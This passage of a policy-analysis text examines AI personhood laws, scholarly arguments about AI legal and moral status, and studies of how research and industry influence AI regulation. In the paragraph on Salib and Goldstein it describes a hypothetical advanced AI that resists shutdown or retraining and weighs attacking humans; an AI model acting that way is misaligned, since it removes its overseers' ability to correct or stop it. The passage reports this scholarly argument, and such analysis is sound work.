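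It cannot replace a law on publishers, though. The AI Act does not apply to a private person who uses AI for personal purposes, so the colleague who posts the picture does not breach it, and anybody with a suitable computer can run a freely available image model at home. A separate 2024 EU directive on violence against women covers publishers. By June 2027 every member state must make it a crime to publish intimate images, real or manipulated, without consent if this is likely to cause serious harm to the person shown. This test resembles the one Franks offered to legislators who felt obliged to mention harm, and it does not depend on the publisher's motive.

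## State laws declaring that AI is not conscious or not a person

Legislators moved first on AI personhood, whereas Citron and Franks needed legislators to adopt their argument about intimate pictures. The legislators wanted to rule out a status that hardly any scholar wants to give to existing systems. Idaho denied personhood to AI in 2022, and North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since passed their own laws. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted bills in 12 states by the start of September 2026. Kentucky may be the thirteenth, since James (2026) reported that month in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Democratic representative there was introducing a bill. Several of the newer bills would also declare that AI systems are not conscious.

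### Experience, moral standing and legal status

These bills conflate three questions: whether an AI system has experiences, such as pain or pleasure; whether it matters morally for its own sake, so that somebody could wrong it; and whether the law should let it hold rights or duties, which is all that "legal person" means. The answers often differ for the same entity.

| | Has experiences? | Matters for its own sake? | Legal person in the United States? |
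|---|---|---|---|
| An adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An elephant | Almost certainly | Most people think so, to some degree | No |
| A company | No | Hardly anyone thinks so | Yes |
| A river | No | Disputed | No, though New Zealand recognises one |
| A chatbot | Unknown; many experts doubt it | Depends largely on the first answer | No |

Lawyers disagree about what makes something a legal person. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a study of the Idaho and Utah laws, describes two leading theories. On the orthodox theory, anything that holds a legal right or duty is a person. On the bundle theory, a person is something with enough of a cluster of legal powers and burdens, such as basic rights and liability for harm. If a state that bans AI personhood let an AI system sign contracts and do nothing else, it would have created a person on the orthodox theory but perhaps not on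 the bundle theory.

### The scholars' positions

Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit, and whether one could ever claim constitutional rights. He answered the objection that a program could not pay for its mistakes as a trustee by saying that somebody could insure it. A harder objection was that trustees sometimes need judgment that nobody can write down in advance, and he thought only experience would show whether a program had it. He took the same approach to constitutional rights, arguing that there would be good reason to treat AI systems as persons if they behaved like people and cognitive science found that similar processes produced the behaviour.

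In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, argued against making AI systems legal persons. They accepted that a legislature could do so, since legal personhood is a human invention. But they warned that people would use such persons to avoid responsibility, and that a victim who won a case against one would have no good way to hold it to account. Other artificial persons have caused similar problems. When the International Tin Council, a body set up by governments, ran out of money in 1985, English courts held that its creditors could not sue the member states, because the council was a separate legal person. Bryson and her co-authors thought this danger outweighed the very uncertain moral interests that AI personhood might protect.

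Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein reached a different conclusion in 2024 by thinking about human safety. They imagined an advanced AI whose goals conflict with ours. People would like to shut it down or retrain it, and it would like to stop them. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In an example with invented numbers, each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim 0. An attacker therefore gets 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. If the AI can own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides can trade. If trade is worth 2 to each side over the following years, peace is worth 3 + 2 = 5, which is more than the 4 from a surprise attack. Neither side then has a reason to attack as long as it expects the other to keep the peace. The AI must be able to sue because otherwise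 people could take its work and refuse to pay, and it would have no reason to trust them.

The argument requires that the AI have persistent goals, that it be able to respond to incentives, and that trade be worth more than victory, but not that the AI be conscious. A system that expected to win easily and keep everything would not be deterred.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and their colleagues were concerned with the AI's own interests. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that some systems may realistically become conscious, or capable of pursuing goals in a morally significant way, in the near future. Sebo and Long had argued earlier that people owe a being's interests some consideration if it has even a one in a thousand chance of being conscious. They do not say that any existing system suffers. They ask companies to acknowledge the question, look for evidence and prepare policies.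 Companies can do all of this without AI systems becoming legal persons, just as a law against cruelty to dogs protects dogs without making them persons.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre 2026), a working paper by a consciousness researcher and the head of the Future of Life Institute, makes the newest case against AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built, though they do not rule out artificial consciousness. They also argue that even a conscious network would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that running systems as swarms makes this problem worse. They warn against letting AI act as a corporate kind of person, because people could lose control.

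Bryson and her colleagues argue against personhood for AI, and Salib and Goldstein argue for it, but neither argument depends on whether AI has feelings. A legislator persuaded by either one would not need to vote on whether AI is conscious.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to consider new liability rules for robots. The options included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a special legal status under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. The resolution could not change the law. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that it did raise the question of whether robots' autonomy meant they needed a new legal category.

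The proposal was about paying victims, but most of the public argument was about whether robots deserved rights. In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics published an open letter to the Commission opposing the proposal. They wrote that it overestimated what robots could do and relied too much on science fiction. They also argued that a legal status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, while one modelled on companies would need humans behind the robot to direct it, and the proposal assumed there were none.

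The second objection is good, but it doesn't address the original problem. Suppose a small business lets an AI agent manage its orders, and the agent deletes a supplier's records without being told to, causing $400,000 of damage.

- Under ordinary law the supplier sues the business or the developer, and usually has to show carelessness or a defect. If neither could have foreseen what happened, the supplier may get nothing.
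- If the agent is a person with no money, the supplier can win against it and collect nothing, while the business says that the agent did the damage.
- If the agent can be a person only when somebody has insured it for $1 million, the supplier is paid in full without proving anyone's fault.

The European Parliament's idea of electronic persons made sense only with insurance, and a law can require businesses to buy insurance without making AI a legal person. The Commission never proposed electronic persons. Its High-Level Expert Group urged governments in 2019 not to give AI legal personality, and in October 2020 the Parliament said in another resolution that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. In 2024 the EU instead revised its product liability rules to treat software as a product. The revised rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

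### Idaho, North Dakota and Utah

The first American laws of this kind had little to do with AI. Representative Tammy Nichols, the Republican who wrote Idaho's law, told a committee in 2022 that groups were using personhood to stop people from exploiting natural resources, and that the agriculture industry had brought her the issue. Her bill denied personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". She had to replace it within a week because the wording could be read to deny personhood to human beings, who are animals, and to companies, which are arguably inanimate objects. The new version said "nonhuman animals" and protected companies.

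Asked for examples of harm, Nichols described a tree in Georgia that owns itself, an orangutan who supposedly brought her personhood with her to Florida, and a planned brothel in Texas whose robots would have workers' rights. Liebman checked all three and found that Nichols had misstated the law in each. For instance, an Argentine appeal court had cancelled the orangutan's personhood before she moved. When Senator Michelle Stennett asked why a company could be a person and an animal could not, Nichols answered only that the bill would not affect companies. The bill passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5.

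North Dakota's 2023 bill had a different origin. Its sponsor, Cole Christensen, told Bloomberg Law that bodies such as the World Economic Forum wanted to phase out Congress and the state legislatures (*Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*). The original text would have banned personhood for AI, nature, animals and even corporations. Legislators cut the ban and put AI among the things excluded from the state code's general definition of "person".

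In Utah, Representative Walt Brooks got the idea for his bill from a constituent. He laughed at it at first, then searched online and concluded that environmentalists were using legal personhood as a weapon. He mentioned a river in Brazil, dairy cows, and Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo whose lawyers had asked a New York court to free her. Six residents spoke against the bill at its first hearing, several of them on behalf of the shrinking Great Salt Lake. One cited a poll in which 60 per cent of Utahns supported a rights-based approach to protecting the lake. The bill became law in March 2024.

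The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 249* (2024) forbids governmental entities, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, real property, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants, nonhuman animals, or any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not human. The law defines legal personhood to cover both the rights of a human being and those of a company, so it rules out full personhood for AI as well as the narrow commercial status that Salib and Goldstein propose.

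Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri repeat the 11 categories and the definitions in Utah's law, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an essay by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review. Washington's sponsor introduced his bill after voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights. It is clearer here who copied whom than it was with Workday's template, because Utah's law came first and three drafters worried about a river or a chatbot are unlikely to have each thought independently of banning personhood for the weather.

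### The challenge to Utah's law

On 29 January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, the group that had represented Happy, and a local lawyer sued Utah. The group's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asked the court to strike the law down. According to Davis's *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, its main argument was that judges have always decided who counts as a person as part of developing the common law, and that a legislature that orders them never to do so takes over their job. The group did not ask the court to grant rights to any animal.

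The State of Utah (2025) replied that the plaintiffs had no standing, because the law had not injured them in a way that entitled them to sue, and that the issue was a political one for the legislature. The trial court dismissed the case on 8 May 2025 as not fit for a court to decide, without answering the constitutional argument. The Regulatory Review still described the case as pending a year later.

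American judges have repeatedly refused to recognise animals as persons, saying that legislatures should decide, so Utah's legislators did what those judges had asked. Liebman argues from the hearings that if legislators decide on the basis of invented examples, courts should stop sending them the question. His criticism of the hearings is fair, but judges would also have to decide without much evidence, and voters cannot remove most judges as easily as legislators.

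### "Nonsentient for all purposes"

From 2025, most new bills concerned only AI, and several addressed consciousness. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and forbid anyone to consider them conscious or self-aware. Under the bill, AI systems could not marry, own property, run a company or bear liability. The Missouri House's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* has nearly the same text, including the phrase "similar traits of living beings", and Wisconsin's AB 959 did too. None of the three had become law by September 2026.

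Tennessee's bill was originally the broadest. It would have excluded AI from the definitions of "person" and "life", and defined a human being to include the unborn from fertilisation, a provision relevant to abortion but not to software. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate replaced this text on 6 April 2026 with a single statement that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any machine. The bill became law that month. FastDemocracy lists votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6.

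The four enacted laws therefore do less than the movement's sponsors hoped, and none of them mentions consciousness. Idaho and Utah forbid the state to recognise AI as a person. North Dakota and Tennessee only define a word in their statutes, so a judge there could still, in theory, develop a new legal status for AI in the common law.

Party lines have also blurred. By Liebman's count, Republicans in Idaho and Utah voted 162 to 5 in favour and Democrats 34 to 3 against. But in March 2026 Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI personhood by 94 to 2, with Democratic votes, and the Kentucky sponsor is a Democrat. The earlier division was probably over rivers and animals rather than AI.

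### The sponsors' reasons

Some of the reasons are religious. Asked how he could be sure that AI would never have an inner life, the Ohio sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, cited *imago Dei*, the doctrine that God made humans in his own image. Mark Pody, a sponsor in Tennessee, wanted a line between machines and "God-created life", according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) develops the argument further, claiming that the American tradition reserved rights such as free speech for humans because of beliefs about their created nature. Ehrett fears that lawyers will extend these rights to AI by analogy with companies. The doctrine can support a vote against personhood, which is a decision about whom the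 law should serve, but it is not evidence about whether a machine feels pain. Religious traditions that reserve God's image for humans have rarely denied that animals feel pain.

Of the reasons given for these laws, accountability is the closest to the scholarship. Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, told Straight Arrow News (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*) that with a ban "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Bryson and her co-authors would agree. Air Canada tried something like this shift in 2024, when it told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay, without needing a special statute.

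In the supplier's case, a ban on personhood would change nothing, because the agent is not a person now. One other clause in Ohio's bill would help. It makes harm caused by an AI system the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", which would point the supplier to the business. That clause would work equally well in a bill with no opinion on sentience. It is less helpful to somebody whom a chatbot has harmed, since that person is the user, and the bill holds developers liable only for defects or negligence. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Straight Arrow News that legislators would do more good by settling whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the liability rules differ so much. (States that have regulated frontier developers have mostly left liability out.)

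Child safety is the weakest reason for these laws. The Tennessee sponsors mentioned teenagers who died after forming attachments to chatbots, but a legal definition of "person" doesn't stop teenagers from confiding in chatbots or require companies to change their designs. At best, the law repeats the message of the reminders required by companion chatbot laws, without showing it to users.

### Copied text and absent experts

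The fullest study of the bills is *Denying Personhood to AI*, which Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander published in May 2026. They found near-identical passages in many bills and considerable evidence that sponsors coordinated across state lines. They also found almost no organised opposition (the opponents of Utah's bill had come to speak on behalf of a lake) and little input from people who study AI or consciousness.

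The three researchers think the bills are premature, which may have influenced their account. But the copying is easy to confirm from the texts, and Liebman's independent account of the Idaho and Utah hearings mentions no AI experts either. Experts are partly responsible for this. Many of them write for journals and companies, and no scholar seems to have offered legislators an alternative text, as Franks did on intimate pictures. But Alexander and Simon (2025) wrote *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* for a general audience in Ohio two months after Claggett introduced his bill, and asked lawmakers to include scientists and ethicists in the drafting.

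They also objected that the bill defines AI so broadly that it might cover a brain implant, and asked whether a patient with one could still marry. This seems far-fetched, because the bill denies status to the system, and the patient would remain a natural person. Their comparison with animals is much better. Animals are not legal persons, so nobody can marry one, but lawmakers have never needed to declare that animals have no feelings.

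### Legal status without a view on consciousness

The comparison suggests that a legislature may reasonably decide whether AI can be a legal person. Personhood is a legal tool, and elected representatives can decide who should have it, as they did when they created companies. Forrest, a former federal judge, points out that American law has never had a single definition of the person. Legislators who say that AI should not own property because they fear machines amassing wealth have made a political choice. They may be wrong, as Salib and Goldstein would argue, but they don't have to wait for neuroscience to settle whether AI is conscious.

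A declaration that AI is not conscious, unlike one that it is not a person, looks like a claim of fact, and Claggett plainly meant it as one. AI Frontiers quotes him as saying that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient". The declaration's defenders can still call it a legal fiction, like the rule that treats an adopted child as born to the adoptive parents, in which case Ohio would not be claiming to know whether AI is conscious. The words "for all purposes under the laws of this state" fit that reading. But a legal fiction is useful only if the law needs it for something, and a ban on AI personhood, marriage or property ownership works without this one.

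Declaring that AI is not conscious could do harm if researchers later found strong evidence that a certain kind of system suffers. Suppose a city then forbade its own laboratories to cause such suffering for no purpose. Tennessee's law would allow this, just as it allows the city to protect dogs. Under Ohio's bill, a company could argue that the city's rule has no basis because state law declares such systems incapable of suffering. The declaration would then block the modest precautions that Long and Sebo recommend, as well as the rights they do not ask for.

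Nobody can say how likely that is. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. It also states that no present system is a strong candidate under any leading theory. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) finds no generally accepted indicator of sentience. The researchers' estimate is well above Sebo and Long's one in a thousand, but it is weak evidence because few AI researchers study consciousness.

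### Expiry and review

Rost complains that the laws close the question permanently and that none has a sunset clause, which would end a law on a set date unless the legislature renewed it. He suggests a ten-year limit. He also proposes requiring the legislature to reconsider the law if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Britain did something similar for animals by setting up a standing committee that advises on their sentience as the evidence develops.

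A legislature can repeal any of these statutes by an ordinary vote, and one legislature cannot bind the next, so it is too strong to call them permanent. The real obstacle to repeal is inertia. Repeal needs a sponsor, a hearing and a majority willing to be seen voting in favor of AI, whereas a sunset clause obliges supporters of the law to make their case again. If they forgot to renew it, little would happen, since AI would still not be a person and courts would only regain the power to consider the question.

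However, a fixed review date would give AI companies a predictable moment to lobby for a legal status for AI that shielded them, by which time they may be richer than they are now. A review triggered by material change would need a body to judge what counts as one, and companies would lobby that body too. Rost also argues for review by analogy with the Dickey Amendment of 1996, after which federal research on gun violence nearly stopped for over two decades. The case shows how institutions can overreact to a signal from legislators, but the amendment concerned research money, and these bills do not.

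A review clause suits the ban on personhood, because whether the ban is wise depends on what AI systems can do and how people use them, and both are changing quickly. It would help less with the declaration about consciousness, because a legislature that does not know whether a machine can feel does not know enough to make that declaration even for ten years. It could leave the declaration out.

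## What studies of many bills and many legislators show

The history of a single law, such as Colorado's, can show how an argument changed on its way to enactment, but not how often such changes happen. People who write these histories also tend to choose laws with a traceable link to scholarship and an interesting dispute, which leaves out the many bills that no scholar noticed. Larger studies avoid some of this bias. Researchers have matched millions of papers to policy documents, run experiments on elected officials, interviewed policy experts and coded news reports. Only some of this work is about AI, and none of the large studies traces an argument from journal article to statute.

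### How often policy documents cite research

Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, searched for 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019 in the reference lists of 2.73 million policy documents. The documents came from Overton, a database that collects them from governments, international bodies, think tanks and charities. They cited only 3.9 per cent of the papers. The share was 12.3 per cent in the social sciences and humanities, but 0.93 per cent in mathematics and computer science. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) gives a similar overall figure, nearly 5 per cent, for papers in Scopus, a different index of research.

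The figure for computer science looks worse than it is. Most papers in mathematics and computing don't concern anything a government could decide. Citations also take years to accumulate. Policy documents had cited 6.5 per cent of the papers from 2010 but only 0.8 per cent of those from 2019, and the data stop in June 2020, before nearly all AI statutes were passed. The Leiden team could match only papers with a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give to articles, which excludes many of the preprints and conference papers in which AI researchers publish. Policy documents cited only about 0.4 per cent of the conference papers that did have a DOI. Papers about AI by philosophers and lawyers probably count under the social sciences and humanities.

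Overton errs in the other direction because it defines a policy document as one written "primarily for or by policymakers", so a think tank's report counts even if no official read it. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) found scholarly references in about 7.7 per cent of Overton's documents and warned that the database overrepresents some countries, sources and topics.

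Even a perfect count of citations would be weak evidence of influence, because officials can act on a paper without citing it and cite a paper without acting on it. Recital 44 of the EU's AI Act repeats three of the tests in Barrett's review of facial expressions but doesn't name her, so the link wouldn't appear in a citation count. In the linguist's case, a bill that cited her paper in its opening findings would count as a success even if it only required schools to send parents a letter.

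Federal agencies in the United States must consider the public comments on a proposed rule, and the final rule usually discusses some of them. Alexander Love studied 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that roughly two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it changed nothing in the binding text. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), Love thinks agencies cite comments without changing the rule to build a record that will stand up in court. They often cite comments that they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

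Tran and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of congressional committees and think tanks, in which Alexander Furnas and two co-authors found that only 5 per cent of the cited papers were cited by both political sides. The overlap may be small partly because the parties care about different subjects. But Carol Weiss's political model, in which partisans look for research that supports a position they already hold, also predicts it.

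### Who brings evidence to the agencies

To study the supply of evidence on AI, Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. They removed short, duplicate and unreadable comments, which left 2,664, and used a language model to extract the citations. In a test on documents that the researchers had marked by hand, the model found eight or nine in ten citations.

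A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, compared with more than nine for a civil society group and nearly ten for a university. Universities cited research roughly eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. About 42 per cent of all citations to research were to preprints, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. More than half of the 779 organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them, including charities, universities and companies, produced 55 per cent of these self-citations.

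Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. They also point out that the commenters most associated with calls for "evidence-based" policy supplied less evidence than any other kind of organisation.

A company may have other reasons for citing little, though. It may explain its position to officials in a meeting, or leave the detailed argument to its trade association. Trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. The researchers also discarded every attachment after the first, and a company might have put its own studies in one of those.

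Tran and colleagues are less convincing when they praise civil society groups as "honest brokers" for the number and variety of sources they cited. Pielke's honest broker presents all the options and lets the decision-maker choose, whereas an advocate can cite many sources in favour of a single option. Tran and colleagues concede that their data do not record which policies a comment supports, so they cannot tell whether a long list of sources widened an agency's choices or narrowed them.

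### Experiments on elected officials

Unlike citation counts, an experiment can show what would have happened if the officials had never seen the research, because chance decides who receives it.

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University designed the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. Green, Crowley and Scott (2019), in *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe its three steps: find out which evidence congressional offices need, prepare a network of researchers to answer quickly, and help the two groups keep working together. The pilot matched researchers with ten offices, which made 79 requests for evidence about children and young people, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

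Max Crowley and colleagues reported the full trial in 2021, in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*. They randomly assigned congressional offices and researchers to either the programme or a comparison group. Afterwards, staff in the programme's offices placed more value on research as a way to understand an issue, and their offices introduced bills that used more research.

This is good evidence that contact with researchers changes what an office does, but a sceptic can question the outcomes measured. Long, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe how the group developed a survey, which it gave to 80 congressional staff, and a method of coding bills for research. Staff who have spent a year with helpful researchers may say in a survey that they value research. Coding of this kind would credit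 a bill for citing the linguist's paper, whatever the bill did with her remedy. Most bills fail, so more research in introduced bills need not mean more in laws. The people who designed the programme also evaluated it. In a later randomised trial with state legislators, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, measured the use of research in legislators' public statements, which are even further from statutes than bills are.

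The Brazilian experiments in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which involved 2,150 municipalities, came closer to actual policy. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay for the results of evaluations of public programmes, and they changed their beliefs after learning the findings. In another, the researchers told some mayors about studies of a cheap and effective measure, sending taxpayers letters to remind them to pay. This raised the probability that a town adopted such letters by 10 percentage points.

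Ten in 100 is a large effect for telling somebody about some studies, but a reminder letter is close to the ideal case. It costs little, brings in revenue, and offends hardly anyone, and a mayor can order it without a vote. A legislator who hears that hiring software should be tested for validity has to deal with companies that object, win the agreement of colleagues, and decide how much unfairness is tolerable. Hjort and colleagues suggest that a lack of information may help explain why governments fail to adopt effective policies. It explains less when legislators already have the information. New York's City Council had the testimony of Raghavan and Stoyanovich in 2020 and still passed a law without the tests they asked for.

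The Brazilian officials valued studies with larger samples more highly, but on average they didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. They may have been right in this case, since people forget to pay taxes everywhere. Still, they paid much less attention to whether a result would hold in a town like theirs than to how precise it was. This matters for distortion because ethical arguments depend heavily on local conditions.

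### Seventeen interviews about industry

Nobody can randomly assign lobbyists, so experiments provide little evidence about companies that work to weaken a law. Researchers who study regulatory capture therefore rely on accounts from people who have seen it or on the traces it leaves in public.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture strictly, as occurring only when industry influence produces an outcome that goes against the public interest. Lobbying that fails, or that leads to a rule benefiting the public, doesn't count. In early 2024, Wei conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. He showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

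| Channel | Interviews that named it, of 17 | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for laboratories and research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data |
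| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to well-known technology executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

The numbers reflect what these experts noticed with a list in front of them. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, so the results don't show that 88 per cent of all experts worry about agenda-setting. The interviews are more useful for describing methods that leave no written record. One interviewee said that companies like to argue over technical details because they will always know more of them than a congressional office does.

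Two findings go against common complaints. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about the amount of influence. The majority feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed the use of rules to affect competition, although critics often accuse large AI companies of wanting heavy regulation to keep out competitors.

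They also gave 14 different answers when Wei asked what AI regulation should achieve, among them preventing harm, innovation, privacy and legal certainty. This makes the definition hard to apply. Someone who puts innovation first will see an amendment that removes a duty on developers as a success for the public, while someone who puts safety first may see it as capture.

There is less disagreement about the figures on access. Wei and colleagues cite the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. According to one interviewee, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that high-level members of the European Commission held that year were with industry. Such access gives companies a better chance of being heard, but neither figure shows what companies gained from it.

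### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. In 49 articles, someone also offered a justification, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

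Of the 100 articles, 25 were ones that members of the research group had shared with one another, and the researchers say that this set deliberately concerned capture. They sampled the other 75 from Reuters, around the global AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first set and 3 per cent of the second, and officials moving to or from industry appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent. Any total for all 100 articles therefore mixes a sample of coverage with a collection of examples.

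The coding was also difficult. Two members of the team read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100. For 35, they had none in common. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on. For example, one reader had marked a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government, and the team removed that label. Such discussion catches mistakes, but the result is the shared reading of seven experts who had met weekly for ten months, and another group might well reach a different one.

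A bigger problem is that the method can't separate capture from an ordinary political disagreement that industry won. One mechanism on the list is "government adopting industry framing." A minister who has listened to both sides and honestly believes that a rule would drive start-ups abroad could receive the same label as one who repeats a lobbyist's briefing. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which their counts don't establish.

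The counts might also be too low. Reporters seldom learn of private meetings, and Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis which found that *The New York Times* took 67 per cent of its quotations on AI from technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. If journalists depend on companies for information, a study based on news reports will miss some of what the companies do.

### Who pays for the experts

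Companies can also influence research long before a bill exists. Wei's interviewees mentioned grants to laboratories, endowed professorships and seats on advisory boards. Academics who study large models often need a company's computers. Birhane and colleagues say that technology companies sponsor the main conferences on algorithmic harm, including the one where they published their paper.

Academics usually reply that the money came without conditions and did not change their conclusions, which is often true. But funding can shift the range of opinion that reaches a committee without changing anyone's mind. One of Wei's interviewees pointed out that a company can back people whose sincere opinions already suit it. If 20 scholars hold a range of opinions and a company funds the five it likes, those five will publish more papers, hire more students and have more time for legislators.

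The same reasoning applies to philanthropists. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. It has been a major funder of the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047 in California. In October 2023 Politico reported that it also paid for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with AI expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said the fellows would draw Congress towards catastrophic risks and away from harms such as discrimination. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and does not direct its fellows' work.

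Two months later Politico described a similar arrangement on the other side. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were supporting AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has run congressional fellowships since the 1970s. Critics feared the fellows would favour light regulation. The association said the companies had no say in choosing them.

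Both replies address the charge that a funder gives orders, but not the concern about selection. There is no public evidence that either funder gave orders, but paying for more advisers from one intellectual community changes the advice an office hears, even if each adviser is scrupulous. The companies have a direct financial interest that a foundation lacks, because they would have to obey the laws on which the fellows advise, although Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic makes this difference less clear. On the other hand, a congressional office without any technical staff has to rely on lobbyists for technical advice. One former congressional staff member told Wei that extra expertise makes offices less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. This could reflect industry influence, or staff knowing which proposals would not work.

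Researchers who study capture have funders too. Wei was a fellow at the research organisation RAND, which funded the study with gifts from its supporters, and Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million in 2023. Wei and colleagues discuss government posts paid for by industry but not those paid for by philanthropies, although they note that other special interests also influence policy. Birhane's laboratory lists grants from the MacArthur, Luminate and Bestseller foundations, among others. This funding is no reason to dismiss either paper, since readers can judge the methods for themselves, but studies funded by foundations deserve the same questions about influence as studies funded by Google.

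Nobody seems to have measured whether funded fellows change bills. Comparing the bills of offices with and without a fellow would not be a fair test, because offices that ask for an AI fellow were probably already interested in AI. A fair test would assign fellows at random among the offices that ask for one, which requires more requests than fellows.

### Relationships or translation

Funders pay for fellowships partly because they believe that policymaking has too few people who can explain research. *Troubling translation*, a 2025 article by Serena Oduro, Alice Marwick, Charley Johnson and Erie Meyer, questions this view of the problem. Drawing on two case studies, it argues that relationships between researchers and policymakers matter more than translation, which is usually pictured as a broker putting a scholar's finding into plain language that an official then understands and uses.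 On this account, a clear two-page summary from a stranger may influence an official less than a phone call from someone the official has trusted for years.

Two cases can show how this happens but not how often. Oduro and Marwick also work at Data & Society, a New York research institute that does this kind of brokerage, and brokers might be expected to like their conclusion. Other evidence also supports it. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a set of interviews about health policy, legislators said that stronger ties with universities would make them trust evidence more and depend less on lobbyists. "It would be great if academics contacted us more," one of them said. All the participants thought the most useful and feasible step would be to expand independent research agencies such as the one that reviews California's health insurance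 bills.

The experimental evidence is more mixed. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration was built around contact between researchers and staff, and it worked, but it also supplied summaries and quick answers, so nobody can tell whether the relationships or the information made the difference. In Brazil, information alone changed what many towns did. A reasonable guess is that officials need trust most when a claim is disputed and they cannot check it themselves, as with most arguments about AI.

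Relationships don't prevent distortion, however. One of Wei's interviewees said that an executive at an AI company had more of a voice in policy debates because he had "so many relationships". Scholars of capture call this kind of influence cultural capture, while those who study brokerage describe something very similar as trust. Which term fits depends on whether the official can still listen to a good argument from someone he doesn't know and act on it.

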